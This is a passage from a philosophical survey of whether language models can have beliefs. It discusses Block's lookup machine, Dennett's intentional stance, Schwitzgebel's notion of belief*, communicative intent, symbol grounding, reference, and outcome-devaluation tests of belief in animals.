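The philosopher Gareth Evans also emphasised that a person can use a belief in many ways. In 1981 he compared a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state may only make it avoid the food. The man might avoid it too, but he might also give it to an enemy, warn a friend or, if he wanted to die, eat it.

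Evans is better known for the generality constraint, which he set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is F, she must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any other property G she has an idea of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* she can think about. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the bath is hot. The state that Julesz's subjects relied on can register many displacements in many places, but it can't be used in thoughts about other things, such as kettles.

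Inferential integration is best understood as part of what it means to guide action. Suppose one of Julesz's subjects wants to win a prize for saying how many columns he moved the block. Her visual system carries information about this, but she can't use it to win. If she knew how depth depends on displacement, she could work out the answer from the depth she sees, but then she would be relying on her belief about depth. The state in her visual system affects her behaviour, but she can't use it for her purposes. That isn't enough for guiding action, because the same is true of her blood sugar, which doesn't guide her actions.

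Integration matters for tracking truth as well. An integrated state can respond to any kind of evidence, including what other people say, while the state in the visual system responds only to the two images. So Stich's examples show that a belief must guide action and track truth across many tasks and many sources of evidence, but they don't show that belief has a third requirement.

The generality constraint is a further demand, concerning which thoughts a system can have. A system could satisfy it without using any of those thoughts. For example, a program could print all hundred combinations of ten names and ten descriptions without believing any of them. Conversely, an animal might use what it knows about its nest for many purposes and still be unable to think of the nest as edible. Denying that such an animal believes anything about its nest seems too strict, although some philosophers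 would deny it because they think fully general thought requires language.

Integration can't be all or nothing either, because people often fail to connect their beliefs. A man who knows his friend is in Peru may still wonder why she hasn't come to lunch. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states we express in words are imperfectly integrated and imperfectly sensitive to evidence, and that the states behind our unspoken behaviour are more integrated and more sensitive to evidence than philosophers have supposed. If so, integration doesn't justify counting only the states we express in words as beliefs.

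The philosopher Declan Smithies thinks that conscious access alone separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. An online essay with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is disposed to judge that a principle of grammar is true. She also believes that if the principle is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. It is natural to say that she believes the principle and is being obtuse, but she is missing only one inference. If her judgement made no difference to anything else she thought or did, it would be much less natural to call it a belief.

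### Block's machine

The visual system has a state that looks suitable, but nobody counts it as a belief. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine with the opposite problem, since it behaves just like a believer but lacks any suitable state. Its programmers list every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on for the hour. Because the list covers whatever the judge might type, the machine converses as well as a person.

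Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge chose from only ten remarks at each turn, the machine would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries to have a reply to the hundredth, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He uses it to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do even if only one was intelligent.

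The example raises the same question about belief. Suppose the judge types that her key is in the blue drawer, and ten minutes later asks where the key is. The machine prints "In the blue drawer". If a person gave this answer, the belief that explained it would also explain her answers to other questions, such as what is in the drawer or whether the judge could lock her front door. The machine takes each of these answers from a different entry, so altering one entry would change only that answer.

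A representationalist can therefore deny that the machine believes anything about the key, without adding to the two requirements. She applies the requirements to inner states, and the machine has no inner state that keeps track of the key and guides its various answers. An interpretationist, who applies them to the system as a whole, will find it harder to say what the machine lacks, because its answers fit what the judge told it and make sense together.

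### Real patterns

Dennett's version of interpretationism uses what he calls the intentional stance. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what would further its goals if those beliefs were true. As a first rule, we assume it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trick of the light or a lie. Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the full sense if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour this way.

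One objection is that this makes belief depend on the observer. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything on Wall Street by following the particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. Dennett replies that they would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't see this would not understand what had happened.

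Dennett also imagines a Martian competing with a human to predict what will happen. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone she calls "dear", who is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

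Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" gave a more exact test. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in black and white stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour. A full list needs 900 entries, each either "black" or "white". We could instead describe the stripes and give the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes about ten yes-or-no entries, so the exceptions take about 90 in all. If half the dots, chosen at random, were the wrong colour, we would save nothing, because no stripes would remain. Similarly, talk of beliefs and desires captures a real pattern if it lets us describe and predict a great deal of behaviour briefly, even with some exceptions.

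By this test, the answers of Block's machine contain a real pattern, which we can summarise by saying that it answers like someone who thinks the key is in the blue drawer. Dennett has a better reply in *True Believers*, where he argues that his criterion, though it mentions only behaviour, severely constrains what a genuine believer is like inside. No machine that could exist has room for the list, so one that conversed as well would have to use the same information about the key in many answers. On this view, rich behaviour is excellent evidence of the organisation that representationalists want. Block could accept this and still hold that the organisation, not the behaviour, makes a system a believer.

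### Superficialism

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel accepts that belief lies on the surface. He holds that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, for example, tends not to buy them, to recoil when she sees them, and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them. Her brain states and low-level mental architecture matter only because they support these dispositions.

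Schwitzgebel's own version of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, is a creature that reacts to dungarees in all these ways but is as different from us inside as possible. If we kept the word "belief" for human architecture and invented another for the alien's, we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, because we rely on that to know which birthday presents to avoid. Schwitzgebel thinks this common element is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief".

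This is a good argument against making belief depend on details of the human brain, but a representationalist need not do that. She can accept the alien as a believer if any kind of state in it plays the right part in its thoughts about dungarees. She has to disagree only about systems like Block's machine, in which no state plays that part. Schwitzgebel does require a believer's dispositions to be robust across a wide variety of situations, and the machine cannot respond after the first hour. But a longer list of stored responses would postpone that failure, and he accepts that on a purely behavioural theory even a block of balsa wood would be a believer if it somehow always acted like one. His own theory is not purely behavioural, because some of the dispositions it includes are dispositions to have conscious experiences.

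### Consciousness

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory of belief narrow dispositionalism if it mentions only dispositions to act and to enter other mental states, and wide dispositionalism if it also mentions dispositions to have conscious experiences. Stalnaker's theory is narrow and Schwitzgebel's is wide. The wide theory does not imply that people lose their beliefs when they fall asleep, because people can have a disposition without manifesting it.

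Philosophers imagine zombies that behave and function just like conscious people but have no experiences. In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies argues that such creatures could not have beliefs or reason from them. On his view, beliefs are open to rational criticism, and only creatures that can be conscious can be criticised in this way. We don't call someone irrational when her visual system misjudges how far something has moved, but we can explain this by saying that she can't check or correct the error using what else she knows. A zombie detective could weigh clues carefully or carelessly, and it seems fair to criticise one who is careless.

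Schwitzgebel argues partly from cases. People disagree about whether zombies have beliefs, but he also imagines a woman who says and does everything we would expect of someone who finds dungarees hideous, while inwardly the sight of them delights her, or only makes her hear a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. He adds that we ask what our friends believe partly because we want to know what they are silently thinking and feeling. He concludes that a being with no experiences could be at best an in-between case of a believer.

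Against the wide theory, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. They also object that Schwitzgebel has not shown that his theory explains more than a narrow one does. His appeal to what we care about partly answers this objection, but we also care whether our friends' beliefs are true, and that doesn't mean a belief has to be true. The example of the woman who inwardly delights in dungarees supports him better, but her delight is a feeling that conflicts with her belief, and a zombie has no feelings to conflict with its beliefs.

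Schwitzgebel does not expect people to agree soon about which machines are conscious, so he introduces a second notion, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently affirms P when someone asks about it directly.
- It often affirms P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, or what obviously follows from P, or writes as if it did not know.
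- If P and its other beliefs* obviously imply something that matters to what it is writing, it commonly states this or enters a state that makes it more likely to do so later.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the right order and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that the models of that time probably had no belief* on such matters, though they were much more consistent on questions like the capital of France.

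Schwitzgebel thinks the notion will be hard to avoid for robots that share our surroundings. Suppose a nursing robot normally fetches a client's pills from a certain drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. It goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. We would naturally explain this by saying that the robot thought they were still there. Because the asterisk is awkward to say aloud, he expects that people will eventually drop it and say that robots believe things.

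Belief* requires neither consciousness nor an inner state that the system can use for many purposes. Block's machine would have beliefs* during its hour of conversation, because it could meet every condition through what it prints. Someone who thinks a believer needs such a state but not consciousness will want a notion somewhere between belief* and Schwitzgebel's belief.

### Who thinks the two requirements are enough

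Narrow dispositionalists and interpretationists can accept that guiding action and tracking truth are enough for belief if the system as a whole does both over a wide enough range of situations. Bennett insists that this range must include behaviour that can be unified by attributing beliefs but not by any simpler description. Representationalists also require that an inner state with the right content itself do the tracking and guiding.

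Some philosophers require more for belief than guiding action and tracking truth. Stich requires that beliefs be inferentially integrated, which mostly spells out what guiding action involves, but he also requires that they be accessible to consciousness, which is a further condition. Evans's generality constraint is also a further condition if we apply it to every belief. Millikan requires a history of selection or learning that gave the state its function. Others require that the state be subject to a norm of truth, which they think is essential to belief. Wide dispositionalists require that the believer be disposed to have certain experiences.

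## Communicative intent, symbol grounding and reference

None of the conditions discussed so far requires a believer to mean anything by what it says, or to use words that refer to things. Sceptics about language models often begin by arguing that a model doesn't mean anything by what it writes, that its symbols get meaning only from other symbols, or that its words don't refer to anything. Herrmann and Levinstein set these issues aside. This works well for communicative intent, but grounding and reference are harder to set aside because a belief has to be about something.

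### Meaning something to a hearer

Paul Grice gave the best-known account of communicative intent in *Meaning* (1957). Suppose a man wants Mr X to know that Mrs X has been too friendly with Mr Y. He could show Mr X a photograph of the two together, which would convince Mr X even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would convince Mr X only if he realised that the man was trying to tell him something. Grice held that the man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. On his account, a speaker means something if he intends to produce a belief or some other response in a hearer, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends the recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for responding.

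Such an intention requires beliefs. The man has to believe that Mr X will see the drawing, can work out why he is looking at it, and has some reason to trust whoever drew it. So a system that means something to a hearer has beliefs. The converse does not follow, because a castaway who has given up hope of rescue may have many beliefs about the tides and no intention of telling anyone about them.

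Shanahan uses communicative intent to contrast a person with a program. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. Bob knows that Alice asked, and he answers in order to tell her what she wants to know. A simple question-answering program built on a language model gives the same answer, but Shanahan argues that it has no idea that a person asked the question or will read the reply. Even if he is right, the program could have a state that depends on where Burundi is and helps it plan a route. We would need a different argument to show that it has no such state.

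A lack of communicative intent does affect the evidence for belief. We usually find out what people believe by assuming that they mean what they say. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who sounds out French sentences without knowing any French. She has beliefs, but we can't learn what they are from her French sentences. If a language model does not mean what it writes, we can't simply treat its sentences as reports of its beliefs.

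Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that without the right intentions and beliefs, a model's sentences have no meaning. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, which suggests that her intention helps determine what "bat" means. If a model printed the sentence without any intention, nothing would determine which kind of bat it was about.

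They do not require the intention to be conscious or easy to put into words. On their account, Sita implicitly intends to say that the animal is stuck if her thought that it is stuck explains why she speaks. This brings communicative intent close to belief, since a state that leads a system to assert its content is also a good candidate for a belief.

They deny that language models have such states, partly because a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the list is the same only at the start, before attention adds information from the surrounding text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets a model connect "it" with "class". Similarly, a model's later activations for "bat" can differ depending on whether the user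 has just asked about mammals or cricket. So we can't rule out an intention just by looking at how the model first encodes a word, though the later differences don't show that the model intends anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens tend to occur together, because that is what it is trained to predict. This is a version of the argument from next-word prediction and has the same weakness.

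### Davidson on thought and language

Davidson denied that a creature without language could have beliefs. Norman Malcolm had described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog does not see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked how we could tell, since the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat was in the oak without believing that it was in the oldest tree, but nothing the dog does seems to distinguish these beliefs.

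This difficulty shows at most that our sentences draw finer distinctions than the dog does. The dog might pick out the tree by where it is and how it smells, and have a belief that no English sentence expresses exactly. Davidson didn't think the difficulty was enough to establish his conclusion either, and in *Rational Animals* (1982) he gave a more general argument:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
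2. To have the concept of belief, it must understand that a belief can be mistaken.
3. It can understand this only if it communicates with others in a language.

To support the first step, Davidson described someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson argued that if the man is surprised, he must be aware that what he believed before differs from what he believes now. This awareness is a belief about a belief. Davidson also thought that no creature could have beliefs unless it could be surprised.

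A common reply is that surprise doesn't require a belief about a belief. The man expected to find a coin and now believes there isn't one. He may also reflect that he was wrong, but reacting strongly to the failed expectation and looking in the pocket again seems to be enough for surprise. Similarly, truth tracking requires a believer to correct its mistakes, but it can do so without thinking of them as mistakes.

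Young children are also a problem for the argument. In a 1983 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, children heard about a boy who put chocolate in one cupboard and went out. His mother then moved it to another. Three-year-olds generally said that the boy would look where the chocolate now was. They seem not to have understood that he could have a false belief, although they could talk and surely had beliefs about chocolate. Defenders of Davidson can say that children of this age understand error in simpler ways that the experiment doesn't detect. But weakening the requirements for understanding error also weakens their reason for thinking that it requires a language.

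Davidson thought people get the idea of error from what he called triangulation, in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. If they usually agree but then differ, they have a reason to think one of them is wrong. He admitted he couldn't show that this was the only way to get the idea.

His argument does not clearly count against language models, since they produce language and write fluently about mistakes, including their own. But a model that only exchanges text with users does not join them in responding to an object they can all observe. Shanahan also uses the word "triangulate", for how people settle disagreements by consulting the world they share. He says a language model cannot do this in isolation.

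### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system rather than parasitic on the meanings in our heads. The symbols in a printed railway timetable, for example, stand for trains only because people read them that way. To illustrate the problem, Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already spoke another language might eventually succeed, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but a person with no first language would go from one meaningless string to another forever.

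Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the system's ability to recognise things with its senses. Other symbols could then get their meaning by description. If someone can recognise horses and stripes, we can teach her the word "zebra" by telling her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, even if she has never seen one.

The symbol grounding problem matters for belief because a state that stands for rain only when someone else interprets it does not seem to be the system's own belief about rain. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text has this difficulty. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that they defined "form" as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or pixels, and "meaning" as a relation between form and something outside language, especially communicative intent.

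Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with an octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It manages the small talk. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus may get away with congratulating her, but it doesn't know what she has made. Finally, a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no useful answer.

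Language models can now give sensible advice about sticks and bears. This doesn't show that Bender and Koller were wrong about the octopus, because the models have read a great deal about both, whereas the octopus had only the small talk of two people. But critics can no longer cite this kind of failure as evidence that models lack grounding. They have to argue that even a system that gives good advice might not connect its words with the world.

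Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about whether the octopus can represent a catapult. They think the octopus carries information about the catapult if it can predict what people will say about one. It is less clear whether the octopus has an inner state that stands for the catapult and affects its predictions. But if the octopus is clever enough, it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. It might conclude that the islands contain objects that fall when nothing supports them, and work out what a catapult would do to a coconut.

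They also reply to the objection that nothing in the world causes a text-only model's states in the right way. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects the model during training, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model's activations. The thing represented also doesn't always have to be a cause of the state that represents it. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. These replies show that perception is not the only possible connection to the world, but they are too permissive by themselves, because by the same reasoning a sofa worn by cats would represent cats.

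Finally, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the objection applies only to systems whose only input is text. Some models also process images, and place the word "cat" and a picture of a cat in the same activation space. On Harnad's view, such a model might need visual connections for only some of its words, since it could learn others by description.

### Contact with the world

Shanahan doesn't think adding pictures is enough. A model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel that usually appears in photographs of dogs. He also argues that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. A robot with a language model comes closer to meeting this condition. But he notes that in the robots he discusses, the language model learned from text before anyone connected it to a body, whereas people learn language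 by doing things together in shared surroundings.

The kennel problem is about truth tracking. We can test whether the model responds to the dog or the kennel by showing it a dog in a field and an empty kennel. Truth tracking also requires evidence, which a system can get with or without a body. An astronomer can't touch a distant galaxy, but she can revise her beliefs about it by reading numbers from a screen. Similarly, a program that looks for a file and gets an error message receives evidence about the file.

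Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model can use new information or respond to a correction even though its parameters normally stay fixed after training, because its activations change during a conversation. It may lose the information when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. On this view, a model could have short-lived beliefs that respond to evidence, even if the information stored in its parameters does not.

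It seems too strong to require every believer to have learned language as people do, even though that history explains much about how people use language. The requirement would again exclude animals that never learn a language. Shanahan's point still supports a weaker requirement, that a system must have some way of being corrected by the facts. Text can provide this correction when the facts help determine which text the system receives, as they do with the error message.

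### Conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that language models may capture much of what words mean without direct contact with the world. They appeal to conceptual role theory, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its role in reasoning.

The view works best for logical words. Someone who accepts "It is raining" and "It is cold" can infer "It is raining and it is cold", and from that sentence she can infer either of the first two. On many versions of the theory, someone means "and" by a word if she is disposed to use it in this way, even if she has never seen anything called "and".

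Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same structure. An AND gate gives the output 1 only if both inputs are 1, but 1 may stand for a high voltage, a bright light or anything else with two states. They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if it joins things that can be true or false, and that no model's outputs can be true or false. The first half of this reply is fair, because the role of "and" can't give meaning to the sentences it joins.

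Other words can have much richer roles. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 study of colour words in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples that matched shades of red with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then match shades of blue with their codes, so it had apparently learned something about how the colours are related. Patel and Pavlick also tested it with rotated versions of the colour space, to check that it had not simply memorised the usual codes.

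Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a state is about, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations. In a mirror image of our world where people use "left" for right and "right" for left, most people would write with the hand we call the left, but they would call it the right. Their books would match ours word for word. A model trained on their books would therefore have the same parameters as one trained on ours, and the role of "left" inside the model would not show which direction it meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar thought experiment, with a language that has the syntax of English but wildly different meanings.

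### Putnam, Kripke and Peano

Semantic externalists answer the mirror-image case by holding that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and taps looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same thoughts about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids each population had been using it for. Similarly, "left" in our books refers to left because of how the people who wrote them used the word.

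A word's history can also matter more than the speaker's beliefs in determining what the word refers to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example of Saul Kripke's. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. If Luke repeats the sentence, it is natural to say that he is wrong about Peano. He would be right if a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because his "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. On Kripke's account, a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that starts when someone gives it to its bearer, so Luke can use the name to talk about Peano because he picked it up from people in that chain.

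Putnam added that we rely on experts to settle what some of our words refer to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these cases undermine the claim that a language model cannot refer because it has only seen text. People have used the words in the model's training text to talk about Peano, beeches and water, and these histories of use may be enough to give the model's words their reference. If so, the model could refer to Peano without any experience of him, just as Luke does. By contrast, if ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of Luke's sentence, the trail would not be about Peano, because the ants don't belong to a community that uses his name.

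To show that isolation need not prevent reference, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to converse and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most of us would say that he has joined our speech community and can refer to things he has never seen.

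It is less clear whether a language model has also joined. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it can't, because a speaker who defers to others must have acquired a concept from them that explains how she uses the name.

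Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, it doesn't follow that a language model believes anything about Peano. They distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers by using them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves the meaning of her text, but nobody thinks the photocopier has beliefs about pesticides. An animal without words also doesn't need a connection to past uses of words to have a belief. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* grants that the history of a model's training text may connect its words with earlier human uses, but argues that externalism leaves something underdescribed. An account of belief, at least, must also describe what the model does with the information it inherits.

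### Can we take the questions separately?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the behavior of the whole system. They say that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, we can observe that it understands the question and answers it. They argue that these abilities are connected to others, so a system that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, desires and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their conclusion that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Cappelen and Dever respond to claims that ChatGPT lacks grounding or a body by arguing that it doesn't really lack them or doesn't need them. They often compare models' abilities with the varied abilities of humans, and they set consciousness aside.

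Cappelen and Dever agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that meaningful language and a mind go together, but they argue in the opposite direction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models lack the necessary mental states and so produce nothing meaningful, while Cappelen and Dever hold that models evidently answer questions and so have mental states. Neither argument is likely to persuade someone who is unsure about both claims. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories make assumptions that suit only human beings, but adds that people's everyday judgements about chatbots reflect such assumptions too. This weakens the observation that ChatGPT understood the question. The observation is some evidence of understanding, but anyone talking to Block's machine would have made it too, so we still need to examine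 what produces the answers.

A more direct challenge to separating the questions is that a state can't track the truth unless it already has content that can be true or false. As the disjunction problem shows, we can't say whether a state is in error until we know what its content is. So we seem to need a theory of content before we can apply the truth-tracking requirement.

The challenge also affects Herrmann and Levinstein's search for a state that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, because a sentence is true or false only on some interpretation. A researcher who labels "New Orleans is in Louisiana" as true is reading it as English. Suppose a woman who knows no Hungarian has a list of Hungarian sentences, and a reliable friend ticks the true ones. She believes that the ticked sentences are true and could win bets on them. One sentence means that it is raining, but when her friend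 ticks it she doesn't reach for her umbrella. Her state varies with whether it is raining and guides her bets, but it is not a belief that it is raining.

If she learns Hungarian, the same tick will lead her to go to the umbrella stand, expect wet streets and not water the garden. This suggests an answer to the challenge. A state's content partly depends on what the state varies with and how the system uses it, so we do not have to determine the content before checking whether the state tracks it and guides action accordingly.

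Neither guiding action nor tracking truth is enough by itself to settle what a state is about. Suppose a program reads messages from people around a town and tells a woman what to take with her. One of its states is active on 40 days of the year. It rained on 36 of these days, and the streets were wet on 39, including three days without rain when street cleaners had been out. Going by these counts alone, we would say the state is about wet streets. But whenever it is active, the program tells her to take an umbrella, and never mentions her shoes. This advice makes sense if the state means that it is raining, but is pointless when the streets are wet only from cleaning. So the better interpretation is that the state is about rain and was wrong on four days.

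This is similar to how Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, and it fits Papineau's account of content. Goldstein and Levinstein caution that researchers may find information in a model that they can use but the model does not. For example, researchers might be able to work out the position in a board game from a model's activations simply because the activations record the moves, even if the model never worked out the position itself.

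The method will not settle every question about content. It may not determine whether a frog's state is about flies or food, or whether the program's state covers drizzle. We can accept this because people's beliefs are often vague too.

The mirror-image world poses a more serious problem. When we described the program as giving advice about umbrellas, we had already interpreted its words. If a system takes in and produces only text, we could reinterpret its input and output together, and its states would track truth and guide action equally well on the new reading. To choose between the readings, we need something outside the text. An externalist can say that the messages came from people who were talking about rain. With a robot that fetches an umbrella, we can rely less on that history, because we can see what the robot does.

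We can still learn a good deal about whether a system has beliefs without choosing between some of these readings. If we visited Twin Earth, we could tell that someone believed their glass was full without knowing what liquid was in it. Similarly, we could find out that a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones and uses the distinction in many tasks, without knowing whether it learned from our books or those of the mirror-image world. But this assumes that the model's states are about one world or the other. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that the states are about neither, the model would be tracking the truth only of sentences as we read them, and we would have no more reason to credit it with a belief about rain than to credit the woman who has the list of Hungarian sentences with one.

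## Testing for belief in animals

Malcolm's dog, which barks up the oak when the cat is in the maple, seems to have a false belief about where the cat is. Davidson denied this because he thought belief requires language. A different worry is that no human sentence expresses what such an animal believes.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, developed this worry after making a case for animal beliefs. We explain why a hungry dog fetches a bone the same way we explain why a thirsty man fetches a beer. Since dogs and people are related and behave alike in many ways, it would be remarkable if beliefs and desires explained the man's behavior but not the dog's.

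Stich then describes Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and starts digging at the spot. Fido knows nothing about what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the ear, and nobody could teach him to tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soya. If a person were this ignorant and unable to learn better, we would not say that he believed anything about bones. The same argument applies to yards and burying. So we seem unable to say what Fido believes, and it is unclear how a belief we can't state could explain his digging.

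This doubt is about the exact content of Fido's belief. Starzak and Newen point out in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that it is weaker than Davidson's conclusion. Stich holds that we can describe a creature's beliefs in our own words only if it shares enough of our other beliefs, so Fido might have beliefs that we can't put into words.

Armstrong thought we could still describe animals' beliefs loosely. On his account, when we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we mean that the dog has one idea that picks out the same man, another that picks out the same door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". It might take generations of animal psychology to find out what these ideas are. Stich objects that ordinary reports of belief don't work like this. If the only person who will audit Jones's class is also the only person who has seen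 a giant panda born in captivity, Jones may believe that his head of department will do the audit without believing anything about her and pandas. Stich allows that we could invent a looser verb for animals, but he denies that research would then uncover an exact content, because he thinks the difficulty comes from how we assign contents, not from ignorance about dogs.

The better reply is to drop the assumption that a belief's content must match a sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) appeals to Stalnaker's account, on which the content of a belief is a division between possible situations that fit the belief and those that don't. Fido's state fits situations in which there is something good to chew under that patch of grass. It doesn't distinguish bone from flavoured plastic, so our description shouldn't either. We can find out where the division lies by burying different things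 in front of him and seeing when he digs. A content this imprecise can still be false, for example if someone dug up the bone while Fido was indoors. This is a reason to doubt the proposal in Hutto's *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* (2013) that the most basic beliefs of animals and people don't represent situations in a way that could be true or false.

Even if we can describe the content of a belief well enough, we may doubt that Fido has it. Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, accepts that a belief about a bone may best explain why Fido rushes up to bone-shaped plastic, but denies that Fido literally has one. One episode of digging or rushing can't settle this. Starzak and Newen suggest looking at patterns of behaviour for signs that a state is "decoupled", meaning it is not tied to any one response and can combine with different goals and other information.

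Some clever behaviour fails this test. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers learn which people are harmless, so the display is not a simple reflex, but learning changes only what triggers it. Once a plover near its nest has classed something as a predator, it uses that information only for the display. To find a decoupled state, an experimenter has to change what an animal wants or has learned and see whether its behaviour changes in the way that makes sense.

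### Rats and the food they no longer want

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with no lever available, they used lithium chloride to make some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. Finally, they returned the lever but delivered no food. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

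Psychologists call this design outcome devaluation. If training had only produced a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever, the illness should not have affected the rats' pressing, because they had never felt ill after pressing. The test had to be run without food, because otherwise a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something disgusting. To press less from the start, a rat had to combine its earlier learning that pressing brings this food with its new dislike of the food. In terms of expected utility, Adams and Dickinson changed the utility of the outcome but not its probability.

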